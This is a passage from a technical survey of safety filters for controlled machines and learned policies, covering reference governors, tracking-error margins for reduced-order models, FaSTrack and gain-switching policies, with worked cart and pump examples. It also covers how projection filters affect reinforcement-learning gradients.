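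The governor then holds the reference constant, because the predicted peak is now exactly 1 and any increase in the reference would push it above 1. After 3.63 units of time, the cart reaches p = 1 and comes momentarily to rest. The governor can now raise the reference to 1, which keeps the cart where it is. If the governor acts only every 0.1 units of time, it makes the change slightly late, and the cart rocks back by less than 0.01 before it settles.

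The governor can also enforce motor limits, because the commanded acceleration can be one of the quantities in y. For the cart with ω = 10, which overshot to 1.51, the formula's first command is 100 times the reference. The governor therefore starts with a reference of 0.01 and then keeps it slightly ahead of the cart. The motor never saturates, so the linear prediction remains correct.

The governor can also allow for disturbances if their size has a known bound. It tightens the limits at each predicted step by the most that disturbances could have added by then. If gusts can accelerate the first cart by up to 0.05 in either direction, the starting reference falls from 0.860 to 0.81. In *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications*, Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that O shrinks as the disturbance bound grows and eventually becomes empty.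 In their design, the controller estimates a slowly varying disturbance and cancels it, so the governor only has to allow for the estimation error. They prove that κ = 0 remains safe as the bound on this error changes over time.

### Explicit governors

Predicting the response of a nonlinear system is harder because there is usually no formula for it. Garone and Nicotra replace the prediction with a Lyapunov function V(x, g), which measures how far the state x is from its resting point under the reference g. The designer also computes a threshold Γ(g) such that the limits hold whenever V ≤ Γ(g). V never increases while g is constant, so if V is below the threshold, the governor can keep the state safe by holding the reference.

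For the cart with ω = 1, the energy of the spring and damper will do:

V = ½v² + ½(p − g)².

Its rate of change under a constant reference is −2ζv², which is never positive. If V ≤ ½(1 − g)², then p − g is at most 1 − g, so p ≤ 1. This gives Γ = ½(1 − g)², and solving V ≤ Γ for the reference gives

g ≤ (1 + p)/2 − v²/(2(1 − p)).

For a cart at rest, the reference can therefore be at most halfway between the cart and the wall. From p = 0 the limit is 0.5, compared with 0.860 for the governor that predicts the response. The energy test is more conservative because it doesn't account for how strong the damping is. Without damping, a cart released at 0 with a reference of 0.5 would just reach the wall at 1.

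Garone and Nicotra let the reference move continuously towards r, at a speed proportional to Γ − V. Two further factors slow it down as it approaches r and keep it a small distance inside the limits. When V reaches Γ, the reference stops until damping lowers V, then moves on. The method needs no optimisation or simulation during operation. For limits with flat sides and a quadratic V, they give a formula for the largest possible Γ.

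The system provably never violates its limits, whatever piecewise continuous reference the policy outputs. If r is constant, g converges to r, or to the last point on the path to r that keeps the margin. The proof assumes that every constant reference has a resting point to which the system returns from any state, that the limits are convex, and that V is below Γ at the start. In practice, the main difficulty is finding V and Γ for a given machine.

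*Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (Nakano, Garone and Notomista, 2026) combines this governor with a barrier function and treats the reference's velocity as the output to filter. The barrier H is a smooth approximation, from below, of the smallest safety margin, where the margins include Γ − V. The condition dH/dt ≥ −α(H) confines the reference's velocity to a half-space, and the governor projects the desired velocity onto it with the half-space formula.

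A barrier filter on the output can be left with no command that satisfies its constraint when the motor is too weak, as happened with some of the higher-order filters on the cart. A reference governor can always hold the reference still, in which case V cannot rise and H cannot fall. The margins account for the actuator limits, so the governor never requires more braking than the motor can supply.

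Nakano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints, under the same kind of PD controller that learned policies use. The arm had to reach a target without any part of it touching a circular obstacle of radius 0.3 m. For this arm, the threshold is

Γ = 6.4 d²,

where d is the distance in metres that the arm would keep from the obstacle if it came to rest at the reference. With d = 0.2 and the arm at rest, the joint targets can be only 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the current angles. The governor thus keeps the targets close to the arm when there is an obstacle nearby.

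In 20 runs from different starting positions, the arm always reached its target, and in the run shown in detail it never touched the obstacle. Nakano and colleagues prove safety in general, but their proof that the arm reaches its target requires the set of safe references to be convex, which an obstacle usually prevents. The arm could therefore stop short of its target in some other layout. Nakano and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their method performs comparably to older explicit governors, but their results include no such comparison.

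### Governors without a reliable model

*Safe Learning Reference Governor* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the equations of motion with a learned measure of how strongly the system reacts to changes in the reference. When the system is near its resting point for the current reference, a change is safe if the limited quantity would never get further from its current resting value than the limit is.

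D is unknown at first, but Liu and colleagues assume that it changes no faster than a known rate L. (Their general condition is slightly weaker.) Once D has been measured for one change of reference, its value for a similar change is at most the measured value plus L times the difference between the two changes. Since D is zero when the reference does not change, the governor has a bound even before the first measurement. It takes the largest step towards r for which the bound is at most d.

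For example, suppose L = 2 and the cart with ζ = 0.5 returns to rest at 0 after every trial. In the first trial, the governor has only the bound that D is at most twice the change, so it allows a reference of 0.5. The cart peaks at 0.58. A reference of 0.71 is now safe, because 0.58 + 2 × 0.21 = 1. The governor allows 0.80 and 0.83 in the next two trials, and every trial is safe as the references approach 0.860, the limit that the model-based governor computed from the equations.

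Liu and colleagues prove that the limits hold throughout learning and afterwards, however early the learning stops. More data only make the governor less conservative. The proof assumes that the system is stable under every constant reference and starts from a safe resting point, that the full state is measured, that the resting values for all references are known, and that trials last long enough to capture the largest deviation. It also assumes a value of L at least as large as the true one.

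The method was tested on a simulated fuel truck, which is hard to model accurately because the liquid sloshes. The truck drove at 25 m/s with a half-full tank and 2,000 kg of fuel. The method limited the difference between the loads on the right and left tyres, divided by the truck's weight. This ratio reaches ±1 when one side carries all the weight and the wheels on the other side are about to lift off.

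During training, the requested steering-wheel angle switched between −50 and 50 degrees every 20 seconds. At first the governor allowed almost no steering. As the data accumulated, the truck steered closer to the requested angle, and the load difference reached its limit without exceeding it. After training, the truck reached the requested angle fairly quickly. Without the governor, the same commands made the load difference exceed its limit.

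The weak point in the proof is its reliance on L, a bound on how fast D can change. Liu and colleagues estimated from 80 sampled points that L must be above 0.28, then used 0.3 and 0.5. But samples only give a lower bound on the true value. If D changes faster than the chosen L allows somewhere between the sampled points, the proof no longer applies, and the successful simulations don't rule this out. The larger value is safer but slows learning.

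In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, Parham Oveissi and Ankit Goel combine a reference governor with a tracking controller that fits a linear model to measurements as they arrive and recalculates its gains from that model. The governor uses the latest model to predict the next 200 steps.

This breaks the proof for κ = 0, which assumes that the system behaves as the earlier model predicted. A reference that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one. The line search may not find a safe one, because it can only keep the old reference or move towards r, and the safe references may all lie farther from r. Oveissi and Goel therefore search over an interval of references, first testing 21 candidates and then searching more finely around the best one. If no candidate keeps the prediction within the limits, the governor picks a reference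 that makes the predicted violations small.

Oveissi and Goel tested this in three simulations: a linear system with two states, a nonlinear oscillator, and a simplified fluid equation with 100 states, of which the governor received only seven. In all three, the limited quantity approached its limit without crossing it. During some periods in the second and third, no candidate passed the test, so the fallback rule chose the reference. Oveissi and Goel claim no guarantee of safety or stability, and three successful simulations are little evidence that the method would work on other systems.

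### What all reference governors require

The inner loop must be stable, meaning that the machine settles at a resting point under a constant reference. Otherwise, holding the reference would not be a safe fallback. A governor can't make up for an unstable tracking controller. If that controller is a neural network, someone must first show that it is stable, which brings back some of the difficulty the safety component was meant to avoid.

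The governor also needs a prediction of the response, or at least a bound on it, which can come from a linear model, a Lyapunov function, or data together with a rate such as L. A loose bound makes the machine slower, but the machine can cross the limit if the bound is invalid.

Finally, the first pair of state and reference must be safe, because every proof proceeds from one safe pair to the next. This condition can fail even when the cart is able to stop in time, as it does at p = 0.8 and velocity 0.6 with ω = 1 and ζ = 1. According to the linear prediction, the reference must be at most 0.71 to keep the cart short of the wall. But with any reference below 1, the controller first commands more braking than the motor can deliver. A governor that allows only commands within the motor's range therefore has no acceptable reference, although full braking would stop the cart at 0.98. A governor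 that includes the motor's saturation in its prediction could send 0.63, and the cart would stop just short of the wall.

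## Safe commands for a simplified model and the tracking error that remains

A reference governor has to predict how the whole closed loop will respond. This is difficult for a walking robot, which has dozens of state variables linked by equations its designers may not trust. But whether the robot hits a wall depends mainly on where its body is. A designer can therefore use a simplified model (called a reduced-order model in control papers) that treats the robot as a point moving at the commanded velocity. The designer works out a safe velocity for the point and passes it to the robot's tracking controller to follow.

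Many robots already accept such commands. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) compares them to joystick commands, which an operator can send without knowing how the tracking controller works. A learned policy can also send them, through a filter that keeps the commanded velocity safe for the point. The real robot can't change its velocity instantly, so it follows the command with some tracking error, and safety depends on the size of that error.

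### The guarantee for the cart

The cart's simplified model is dp/dt = v_s, where v_s is the commanded velocity. With h = 1 − p, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes

v_s ≤ αh,

where α is a positive constant. The filter needs neither the cart's mass nor the strength of its motor. The hardest case is a policy that always proposes to go faster, so that the filter sends v_s = αh all the time. A cart that followed this command exactly would approach the wall more and more slowly and never reach it.

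The real cart moves at v = v_s + e, where e is now the error in velocity. So dh/dt = −αh − e, which has the solution

h(t) = exp(−αt) h₀ − ∫₀ᵗ exp(−α(t − s)) e(s) ds.

Suppose the error decays at a rate λ greater than α, so that |e(t)| ≤ |e₀| exp(−λt). The integral is then at most exp(−αt) |e₀|/(λ − α), and h never becomes negative if

h₀ ≥ |e₀|/(λ − α).

With α = 1, λ = 3 and e₀ = 0.5, the cart must start at least 0.25 from the limit. If it starts at 0.2 and the error decays at exactly the rate λ, the cart passes the limit after 0.80 units of time and goes as far as 0.009 beyond it. If a positive error decays at the rate α or more slowly, the cart eventually crosses the limit, however far away it starts.

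The filter is designed without regard to the motor's strength, but the error can decay as assumed only if the motor is strong enough. A cart that starts at h₀ = 0.25 with an error of 0.5 has a velocity of 0.75. For the error to decay at the rate 3, the cart must initially decelerate at αv + λe₀ = 2.25. Its motor delivers at most 1, so no controller can satisfy the assumption from this start. Even full braking would stop the cart only at p = 1.03.

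### A velocity loop that lags

The simplest velocity controller pushes in proportion to the error:

dv/dt = −λ(v − v_s).

If v_s were constant, the error would decay at exactly the rate λ. But v_s = αh falls as the cart approaches the wall, and this keeps creating new error:

de/dt = −λe + αv.

In one example, α = 1, λ = 2, and the cart starts at p = 0 with velocity 1. The command also starts at 1, so the initial error is zero. λ is greater than α, and h₀ = 1 is larger than the guarantee requires. Yet the error grows to 0.32, and the cart passes the limit at velocity 0.21 and peaks at p = 1.067. The controller never commands a deceleration above 0.65, so motor limits don't explain the overshoot. The guarantee doesn't apply because its assumption implies that an error starting at zero stays at zero.

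Writing out the controller's acceleration gives

u = −αλ(p − 1) − λv.

This is the position controller from the previous section with its reference at the wall and with ω² = αλ and ζ = ½√(λ/α). It oscillates when ζ < 1, which is when λ < 4α. From the same start, the cart peaks at 1.145 with λ = 1.5 and at 1.006 with λ = 3, and with λ = 4 it never reaches the limit. Even when λ ≥ 4α, a cart that starts too fast can cross the limit once, but an initial velocity of at most λh₀/2 prevents this.

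The designer can also remove the lag by adding the command's own rate of change to the controller:

u = −αv − λ(v − v_s).

The error now obeys de/dt = −λe, so the guarantee applies. From the same start, the cart has to decelerate at 1 at first, then more and more gently. This extra term is simple for a cart, but computing it for a robot requires the equations of motion.

### An error that never vanishes

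Wind, friction and delays can keep the error from dying out. If the error only stays within a bound, |e| ≤ δ, then dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ. The right-hand side is zero at h = −δ/α, so a cart that starts inside the limit can't go more than δ/α past it. A constant error of δ brings the cart arbitrarily close to that point. With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the cart can end up to 0.1 beyond the limit.

Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety. The system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and goes to zero as the disturbance does. The name is modeled on input-to-state stability, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989 for systems that settle near their resting point despite disturbances.

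To protect the original limit, the designer tightens it by δ/α. The command becomes

v_s = α(h − δ/α) = αh − δ,

and the worst error then gives dh/dt ≥ −αh, so h stays non-negative. The cost is that a cart that tracks perfectly stops at 0.9 instead of approaching 1.

We can treat the lag of the simple velocity loop in the same way. If the cart's speed never exceeds v_max, the term αv creates an error of at most αv_max/λ. Dividing by α gives a margin of v_max/λ. In the example, the margin is 0.5 and the cart overshot by only 0.067, so the method is safe but very cautious. For a given top speed, the margin doesn't depend on α, so only a faster velocity loop reduces it.

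### Tests on robots

*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) proved the rate condition for robots in general. A function V measures the velocity error, weighted by the robot's inertia, and must fall at the rate λ. The robot stays safe if λ > α and it starts with h₀ ≥ V₀/α_e, where α_e is proportional to λ − α and also depends on the robot's inertia and on how steeply h can change. For the cart, this is the condition derived above.

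The term "model-free" is accurate for the filter but not for all three tracking controllers analysed with it. The first controller only damps the velocity error, so gravity and the changing command both act as disturbances. The second also compensates for gravity. Only the third, which uses the robot's full equations of motion, makes the error decay exponentially while the command changes. The strict safety guarantee therefore requires the model that the filter was meant to avoid, while the other two controllers provide input-to-state safety.

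A simulated point mass moving past two round obstacles shows the difference. Its controller only damps the error, with a gain of 1, so λ = 1. The mass avoids the obstacles when α is 0.1 or 0.2, but not when α is 0.5 or 1, even though 0.5 is less than λ. Molnar and colleagues conclude that α must be small enough. The condition λ ≥ 4α limits α to at most 0.25, which fits all four runs. The calculation for the wall also applies to a single round obstacle, because curving around it can only increase the second derivative of the distance. It doesn't cover the moment when another obstacle becomes the nearest.

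They also simulated a Segway in a task much like the cart's. It had to drive at 1 m/s and stop before a wall 2 m away. With α = 0.5, the commanded speed is the smaller of 1 and 0.5(2 − p). A Segway has to lean before it can slow down, so it can't follow the command exactly, but it stopped short of the wall. In a second simulation, they steered it around obstacles.

The hardware tests used a racing drone and a four-legged Unitree A1 robot with 12 actuators. Both used α = 0.2, so the filter let them approach an obstacle one metre away at no more than 0.2 m/s. A desktop computer sent the drone its safe velocities by radio, and the drone's ordinary flight controller tracked them. The A1 sidestepped around the obstacles in one test and turned to walk around them in another. Both robots reached their goals safely.

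Molnar and colleagues describe these runs as provably safe because α was small enough for how well the robots tracked commands. But they give no λ for either robot, and they chose the drone's α from simulations of the simplified model. That model follows every command exactly, so those simulations can't show whether the real drone tracks fast enough. The tests are good evidence that one simple filter works on very different machines at low speed, but they don't prove that the safety guarantee holds for them.

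Other researchers have tried to fill this gap with data. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, note that the decay rate is often unavailable, so engineers tune α by hand. They train a neural network to represent the function V and use it to estimate the decay rate of the robot's built-in velocity controller. The error may not decay at that rate everywhere, so they bound how often it decays more slowly, which gives a safety condition that holds with a certain probability. They tested the method on a UR5e robot arm. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) extends model-free filters to systems of any relative degree.

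Compton, Cohen and Ames, in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), learn the safety margin instead. For each state, they search for the smallest margin in the simplified model's filter that keeps the full model safe over a simulated horizon. This search can be too slow to run in real time, so they train a network to predict its result. With the learned margin, the hopping robot ARCHER moved safely through cluttered spaces. However, the network can underestimate the margin needed, and the simulation covers only a finite time.

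### Errors that grow before they shrink

A robot may have to increase its tracking error before it can reduce it. For example, a Segway slows down by first rolling its wheels forward so that it leans back. It is hard to find a function V that falls at every instant for such a machine. Liu and Mallada (2025) say in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* that a systematic method for finding one exists only for fully actuated systems, which have an actuator for every degree of freedom.

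Their recurrent tracking function has to satisfy a weaker condition. From every state in the region considered, there must be a time t, no later than a fixed τ, at which

V(t) ≤ exp(−βt) V(0).

V may rise in between. If the error satisfies |e(t)| ≤ M|e₀| exp(−βt) for some M, the designer no longer has to search for a special V, because the error's length |e| is a valid choice for any rate slightly below β, provided that τ is long enough.

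Liu and Mallada prove that the system stays safe if β > α and it starts far enough from the limit. For the cart, the required distance becomes

h₀ ≥ M|e₀|/(β − α).

An error that can double before it decays (M = 2) thus doubles the distance. The earlier example would need 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Molnar and colleagues had already remarked that their theorem extends to errors with such a factor M, so the safety result isn't entirely new. Liu and Mallada add a condition that an engineer can check over short stretches of time, and they plan to verify it from recorded trajectories.

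Liu and Mallada also correct a mistake in the earlier paper by Molnar and colleagues, whose formula for the effect of disturbances omits a division by α_e. Suppose the cart has α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, its controller accounts for the changing command, and a constant disturbance adds 0.01 to its acceleration. The tracking error settles at 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the cart approaches a point 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 past the limit. The original formula gives a bound of only 0.07 on this overshoot. The corrected formula gives 0.25, and the cart stays within it.

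Liu and Mallada's only experiment simulates a point mass moving among round obstacles, with a velocity gain of 8. They calculate β = 2.45 and M = 3.24. The rate β is well below 8 because the desired velocity changes as the mass approaches its goal. The mass stayed safe with α = 0.5. It entered an obstacle with α = 5, which exceeds β. It also entered one with α = 1, where it started too close to the obstacle given its initial tracking error.

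These values of β and M hold only while the filter leaves the command unchanged. Near an obstacle the filter changes it, and Liu and Mallada treat this change as a disturbance. The run with α = 0.5 is therefore consistent with the theorem, but only the weaker input-to-state guarantee applies near the obstacles.

### Computing the worst error in advance

In *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a program computes the largest possible tracking error before the robot moves. The planner then treats every obstacle as if it were larger by that amount, so the error doesn't have to decay.

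The program solves a pursuit game in which the real system's controls minimize its distance from the simplified model, while the model's controls and disturbances such as wind maximize it. For each starting relative state, the program computes the largest distance that will ever separate the two under optimal play. The smallest of these distances is the tracking-error bound. The solution also provides the tracking controller that keeps the real system within that bound.

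For the cart, we can solve the game by hand. Let the simplified model be a target whose velocity can change instantly to any value between −c and c. If the target moves away at full speed, the cart must eventually match its velocity c. If the target then reverses, the cart approaches it at a relative velocity of 2c and needs a relative distance of (2c)²/2 = 2c² to cancel that velocity. The cart therefore does best to trail the target by c² before the reversal, so that it ends up c² past the target afterward, which makes the tracking error bound c². A target with a top speed of 0.5 must stay at p ≤ 0.75, and halving its top speed cuts the margin to a quarter.

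The bound holds for any plan because it assumes a planner that makes the tracking error as large as possible, which no real planner tries to do. A learned policy could therefore replace the planner, as long as its commands stay within the simplified model's limits and avoid the enlarged obstacles. The robot needs the optimal tracking controller only when the error is about to exceed the bound, and can otherwise use any controller.

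Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, extended the method to cases where the target can outrun the system. The bound then grows with time at a known rate, and the guarantee covers a finite run. They tested three pairs of models in simulation, including these two:

| | Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| States in the real system's model | 5 | 10 |
| States in the simplified model | 3 | 3 |
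| Tracking-error bound | 0.065 | 0.9 m |
| Time to compute the bound | 23 hours | 12 hours |

The car moved towards its goal among obstacles that it discovered on the way. Its tracking error stayed below 0.05 whenever it used the optimal controller, because neither the planner nor the random disturbances were as adverse as the worst case in the game. After the long initial computation, looking up the control took about 2 milliseconds per step. The quadrotor also stayed within its bound, even under worst-case wind.

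The program uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, so the car's five states, which required a grid of about 55 million points, were already at the practical limit. The computation was feasible for the quadrotor only because its equations split into three independent parts with at most four states each. Chen and colleagues suggest approximate methods for larger systems.

The guarantee also requires the robot to detect obstacles at least as far away as the tracking-error bound plus the distance the planner can cover in one step. This range is sufficient only if the simplified model can stop instantly. The more detailed model must also be accurate, apart from disturbances within the assumed limits.

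### Reducing the error with adaptive control

A margin large enough to cover the worst error can leave the machine with a small operating range. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (Zhao, Kolmanovsky and Hovakimyan, 2022) therefore reduces the error first and uses a reference governor to handle the remaining error.

The system is linear, with an unknown force f that may depend on time and on the state. An adaptive controller runs a model of the system alongside the real one. At every sample it estimates f from the difference between the two, smooths the estimate with a low-pass filter, and subtracts it from the command. The governor predicts the response of an ideal system without f and tightens the limits by a proven bound on the difference between the real and ideal systems.

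The bound on the state error has two parts. One shrinks as the filter's bandwidth increases, the other as the controller samples more often. Suppose an unknown force can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.1, and the velocity loop has λ = 2. Without compensation, the velocity error can reach 0.05. If the estimate is perfect, a filter with bandwidth 20 reduces the bound to about 0.008, and one with bandwidth 100 to about 0.002.

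The robust governor in the previous section let possible disturbances accumulate over the predicted steps. Here the tightening is the same at every step, which Zhao and colleagues consider a major advantage. They also bound the error in each state variable separately, so a large error in one doesn't needlessly tighten the limits on the others.

In theory, the designer can tighten the state limits by as little as they like, but the actuator limits must leave enough force in reserve to cancel f. A fast filter also passes high-frequency signals to the actuators and makes the loop less robust.

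The proof requires that f act through the same channels as the actuators, as a headwind does on a cart. The designer must also know how large f can be and how fast it can change with time and the state. Zhao and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a flight-control problem.

### Letting the policy choose the gains

A policy can also adjust the tracking controller instead of sending it commands. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, give the policy a finite table of controller gains for a quadcopter, each of which stabilizes the tracking loop. At every step the policy picks an entry, and the controller uses it to follow a fixed path to a hovering point. They argue that every entry keeps the tracking error in a safe set, so any policy is safe without a filter, even during training.

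The proof covers only a fixed vector of gains k. It constructs a function V = zᵀP(k)z, where z contains the tracking errors and the matrix P(k) depends on k. The state can't leave the ellipsoid V ≤ ρ as long as k stays the same. A different k has a different ellipsoid, so the state may be outside the new one when the policy switches. If every k the policy could choose kept the state in the same set, the state would stay there despite the switching, but the proof doesn't show this.

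A policy that switches between two stable gains can drive the cart past its position limit. The cart's controller is u = −k_p p − 0.2v, which pulls it towards p = 0, and the policy can set k_p to 1 or 0.25. If the cart starts at rest at p = −0.5, either gain on its own keeps it between −0.5 and 0.5 and brings it to rest at 0. But if the policy sets k_p to 1 whenever the cart moves towards 0 and to 0.25 whenever it moves away, the cart picks up speed under the strong pull and then travels further against the weak one. Each swing is 28% larger than the last, with peaks at 0.64, −0.82 and 1.04. The third peak is past the limit, even though the motor never saturates.

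More damping solves the problem for the cart. With u = −k_p p − v, the function

V = p² + pv + v²

falls under both gains and under every value between them. If V starts at or below 0.75, p can never exceed 1, however the policy switches. A designer who can't find such a common function can instead require the policy to keep each gain for a minimum time, long enough for the error to shrink by more than a switch can add.

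The proof has a smaller gap even for fixed gains. Tsai and colleagues require ρ to exceed a certain multiple of the squared bound on the path's fourth derivative. That threshold must also include the largest eigenvalue of P(k), because V and the squared length of z are different quantities. When that eigenvalue is above 1, the stated condition can allow a ρ that is too small.

In simulations, four policies each flew 40 runs of 10 seconds, and none ended unsafely. The trained policy earned the highest reward and switched gains about 27 times per run, while a policy that chose gains at random switched about 987 times in 1,000 steps.

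Random switching is a mild test because, when the gains change at almost every step, the quadcopter responds roughly as it would to their average, which is also stable. The dangerous pattern for the cart was slow switching in time with its swings, which random choices are very unlikely to produce. Tsai and colleagues say that they impose a minimum time between switches, but 987 switches in 1,000 steps rule out a minimum longer than one step, and the proof doesn't use one. Even for the conditions they tested, 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

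## What projection does to learning and to task performance

A filter can keep a plant safe and still make it run badly. Suppose the two pumps again share a power supply, so that u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, and the plant's cost is

(u₁ − 1)² + 9(u₂ − 1)².

A policy that doesn't account for the shared limit outputs (1, 1), where the cost would be zero. Projection changes this to (0.5, 0.5), which has a cost of 2.5, although the permitted output (0.1, 0.9) has a cost of only 0.9. Projection splits the shortage equally between the pumps because it measures distance in units of power and doesn't use the cost.

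The cart has only one output, so the closest permitted value is often also the best. If the reward falls steadily on both sides of the proposal, and the proposal lies outside the permitted interval, the best permitted value is the nearest end of that interval. The loss appears when several outputs share a limit, or when the reward has more than one peak.

### Choosing the best safe output directly

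The action-value function Q(x, u) gives the expected total reward after sending output u in state x and choosing the best outputs from then on. Q-learning estimates this function from data, and the policy sends the output with the highest estimate. For the pumps, Q is minus the cost above.

Gros and colleagues show that projecting this output generally loses optimality. They propose maximising Q over the admissible outputs instead. If Q is correct for all safe pairs of state and output, this gives the optimal safe policy, since a better one would need an admissible output with a higher Q in some state. For the pumps, the search returns (0.1, 0.9). A system that never sends unsafe outputs also produces no data about them, so the estimated Q can peak at an unsafe output where the estimate is meaningless. Projection would start from that peak, whereas the search over admissible outputs excludes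 it.

The limit must also apply during training. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted maximum of Q in the next state, and that maximum must cover only admissible outputs. Otherwise the pumps' learner would predict a penalty of 0 at the next step, as though both pumps could run at full power, when the lowest achievable penalty is 0.9. SARSA, a variant that uses the output the policy actually sends next, doesn't need this restriction if the policy sends only safe outputs.

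The price is computation. When Q is a neural network it can have many peaks, and the controller has to search among them at every step. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, look for a compromise that is nearly as cheap as projection. They keep the projection but change how it measures distance, minimising

(u − w)ᵀ W (u − w), with W = −∇²Q(x, w),

where w is the proposal and ∇²Q contains the second derivatives of Q with respect to the output. A direction in which Q falls off steeply gets a large weight, so the filter avoids moving the output that way. For the pumps, W has 2 and 18 on its diagonal and the weighted projection gives exactly (0.1, 0.9). An engineer would get the same answer from ordinary projection by measuring the second pump's power in units a third as large.

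The weighted projection is exact whenever Q is quadratic in u and w is its peak. For other functions, Lin and Xu bound the loss in value by

L₂D³ / (3μ³),

where L₂ limits how fast the second derivatives change, μ² is the smallest curvature in the region considered, and D is the largest weighted distance from the proposal. They also prove that weighted projection does at least as well as the ordinary kind if the gain that the curvature predicts is no smaller than this bound. For the pumps the predicted gain is 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 and the bound is zero. In their quadrotor simulations, the weighted filter stayed safe, lost less value than ordinary projection and ran fast enough for real-time use.

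The method needs the curvature of Q at the proposed output, which is unsafe whenever the filter has to act. Lin and Xu learn Q from recorded runs of the existing controller. If a filter was active in those runs, the curvature at unsafe outputs is extrapolated. An error in the curvature can't make the filtered output unsafe, because the admissible set stays the same, but it can make the weighted projection worse than the ordinary one. The safety proof also assumes that an admissible output exists at every step, which the one-step position check for the cart did not ensure.

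### Training with the filter in place

A policy can also learn to account for the filter if the filter is active during training. Markgraf and colleagues compare in detail the two ways to set this up.

One approach is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy outputs w, the filter sends u = P(w) to the machine, and the learning algorithm records w along with the reward and the next state. The filter's effect is then part of how the environment responds to w, so the algorithm needs no change and whatever theory covers it still applies.

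The other option is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The algorithm then records u, and training differentiates through the projection using one of the differentiable layers described earlier.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Both treatments follow the same sequence from state to proposed output to safe output to next state, and differ only in where the algorithm separates the policy from the environment. That choice can still affect whether training finds the best policy.

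### The gradient that projection removes

A deterministic policy proposes one definite output w = π(x) in each state. Many algorithms improve such a policy with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates Q. Without a filter, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[∇π(x) ∇Q(x, u)],

where J is the expected total reward, ∇π is the derivative of the proposal with respect to the network's weights, and ∇Q is the derivative of Q with respect to the output. In words, the critic's slope indicates which way the output should move, and ∇π translates this into a change of the weights.

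With the filter as the policy's last layer, the chain rule inserts the derivative of the projection, M:

∇J = E[∇π(x) M ∇Q(x, u)].

If the proposal violates a flat limit a·u ≤ b, the half-space formula is P(w) = w − ((a·w − b)/‖a‖²) a, and differentiating it gives

M = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying a vector by M removes its component along the direction a, which is perpendicular to the boundary. M equals NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions parallel to the boundary. Gros and colleagues derive this for any number of flat limits, with N spanning the directions parallel to all the active ones. For curved limits, M has an extra factor. For example, if the permitted set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 2 from its centre, M also halves the component parallel to the boundary.

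For the pumps, a = (1, 1) and N has the single column (1, −1)/√2. At the projected output (0.5, 0.5), the slope of Q is (1, 9), so the critic's estimate rises with more power to either pump, and faster for the second. Multiplying the slope by NNᵀ gives (−4, 4), so the training step shifts power from the first pump to the second. Training continues this shift until the policy outputs (0.6, 1.4), which the filter projects to (0.1, 0.9), the best permitted output, so training with the correct gradient removes the loss that projection caused.

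Leaving M out biases the gradient. At (0.1, 0.9) the slope of Q is (1.8, 1.8), so an algorithm that omits M would keep raising both proposals indefinitely. The filter cancels these increases in this state, but the same network serves all states, so the weight changes also alter its proposals elsewhere, including where the filter doesn't act.

The missing component harms training when the best output is in the interior of the permitted set. Suppose the plant's needs change and both pumps should run at 0.2, with Q = −(u₁ − 0.2)² − (u₂ − 0.2)². The policy still proposes (1, 1), so the filter sends (0.5, 0.5). The slope there is (−0.6, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the boundary, so NNᵀ maps it to zero. Training therefore gets no signal from this state to reduce the total, although using less power would be safe and would increase Q.

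At a corner of the permitted set, so many limits can be active that no direction is parallel to all of them, and M is then zero. The cart has only one output, so M is zero in every state where the filter acts. Where M is zero, the policy can improve its proposal only through what it learns in other states.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying cause *action aliasing*, meaning that many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe output. For the pumps, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all become (0.5, 0.5). At a corner of the safe set, a wedge of proposals shares one output. When the pumps' individual ranges are also enforced, (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1) and (2, 0) all become (1, 0).

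When the filter is part of the environment, training doesn't compute M, but aliasing still affects the critic. The critic estimates the value of proposals, and proposals with the same output have the same value. For example, when both pumps should run at 0.2, the correct value is −0.18 at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (3, 3). The critic is flat along this line, so its slope doesn't move the policy. If the critic has no errors, the policy gets the same gradient as it would from differentiating through the filter, because the chain rule makes the slope with respect to the proposal w equal to M times the slope with respect to the output u.

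Real critics have errors, and here they can help. A network fitted to scattered data may slope slightly where the true function is flat, and this slope can lead the policy back towards the safe set. These errors can't help when the filter is inside the policy, because M deletes the perpendicular component exactly, however accurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in that case.

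Both problems appeared in experiments where a critic was trained for one fixed state and the policy then took 50 steps. In a quadrotor state where the best output was safe, the policy with the filter in the environment stopped at an unsafe proposal, whose projection wasn't the best output either. With the filter in the policy, the proposal made no progress perpendicular to the boundary, and in a navigation task it got stuck at a corner of the permitted set.

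Krasowski and colleagues, whose benchmark compared replacement, projection and masking, had already reported performance problems that Markgraf and colleagues link to aliasing.

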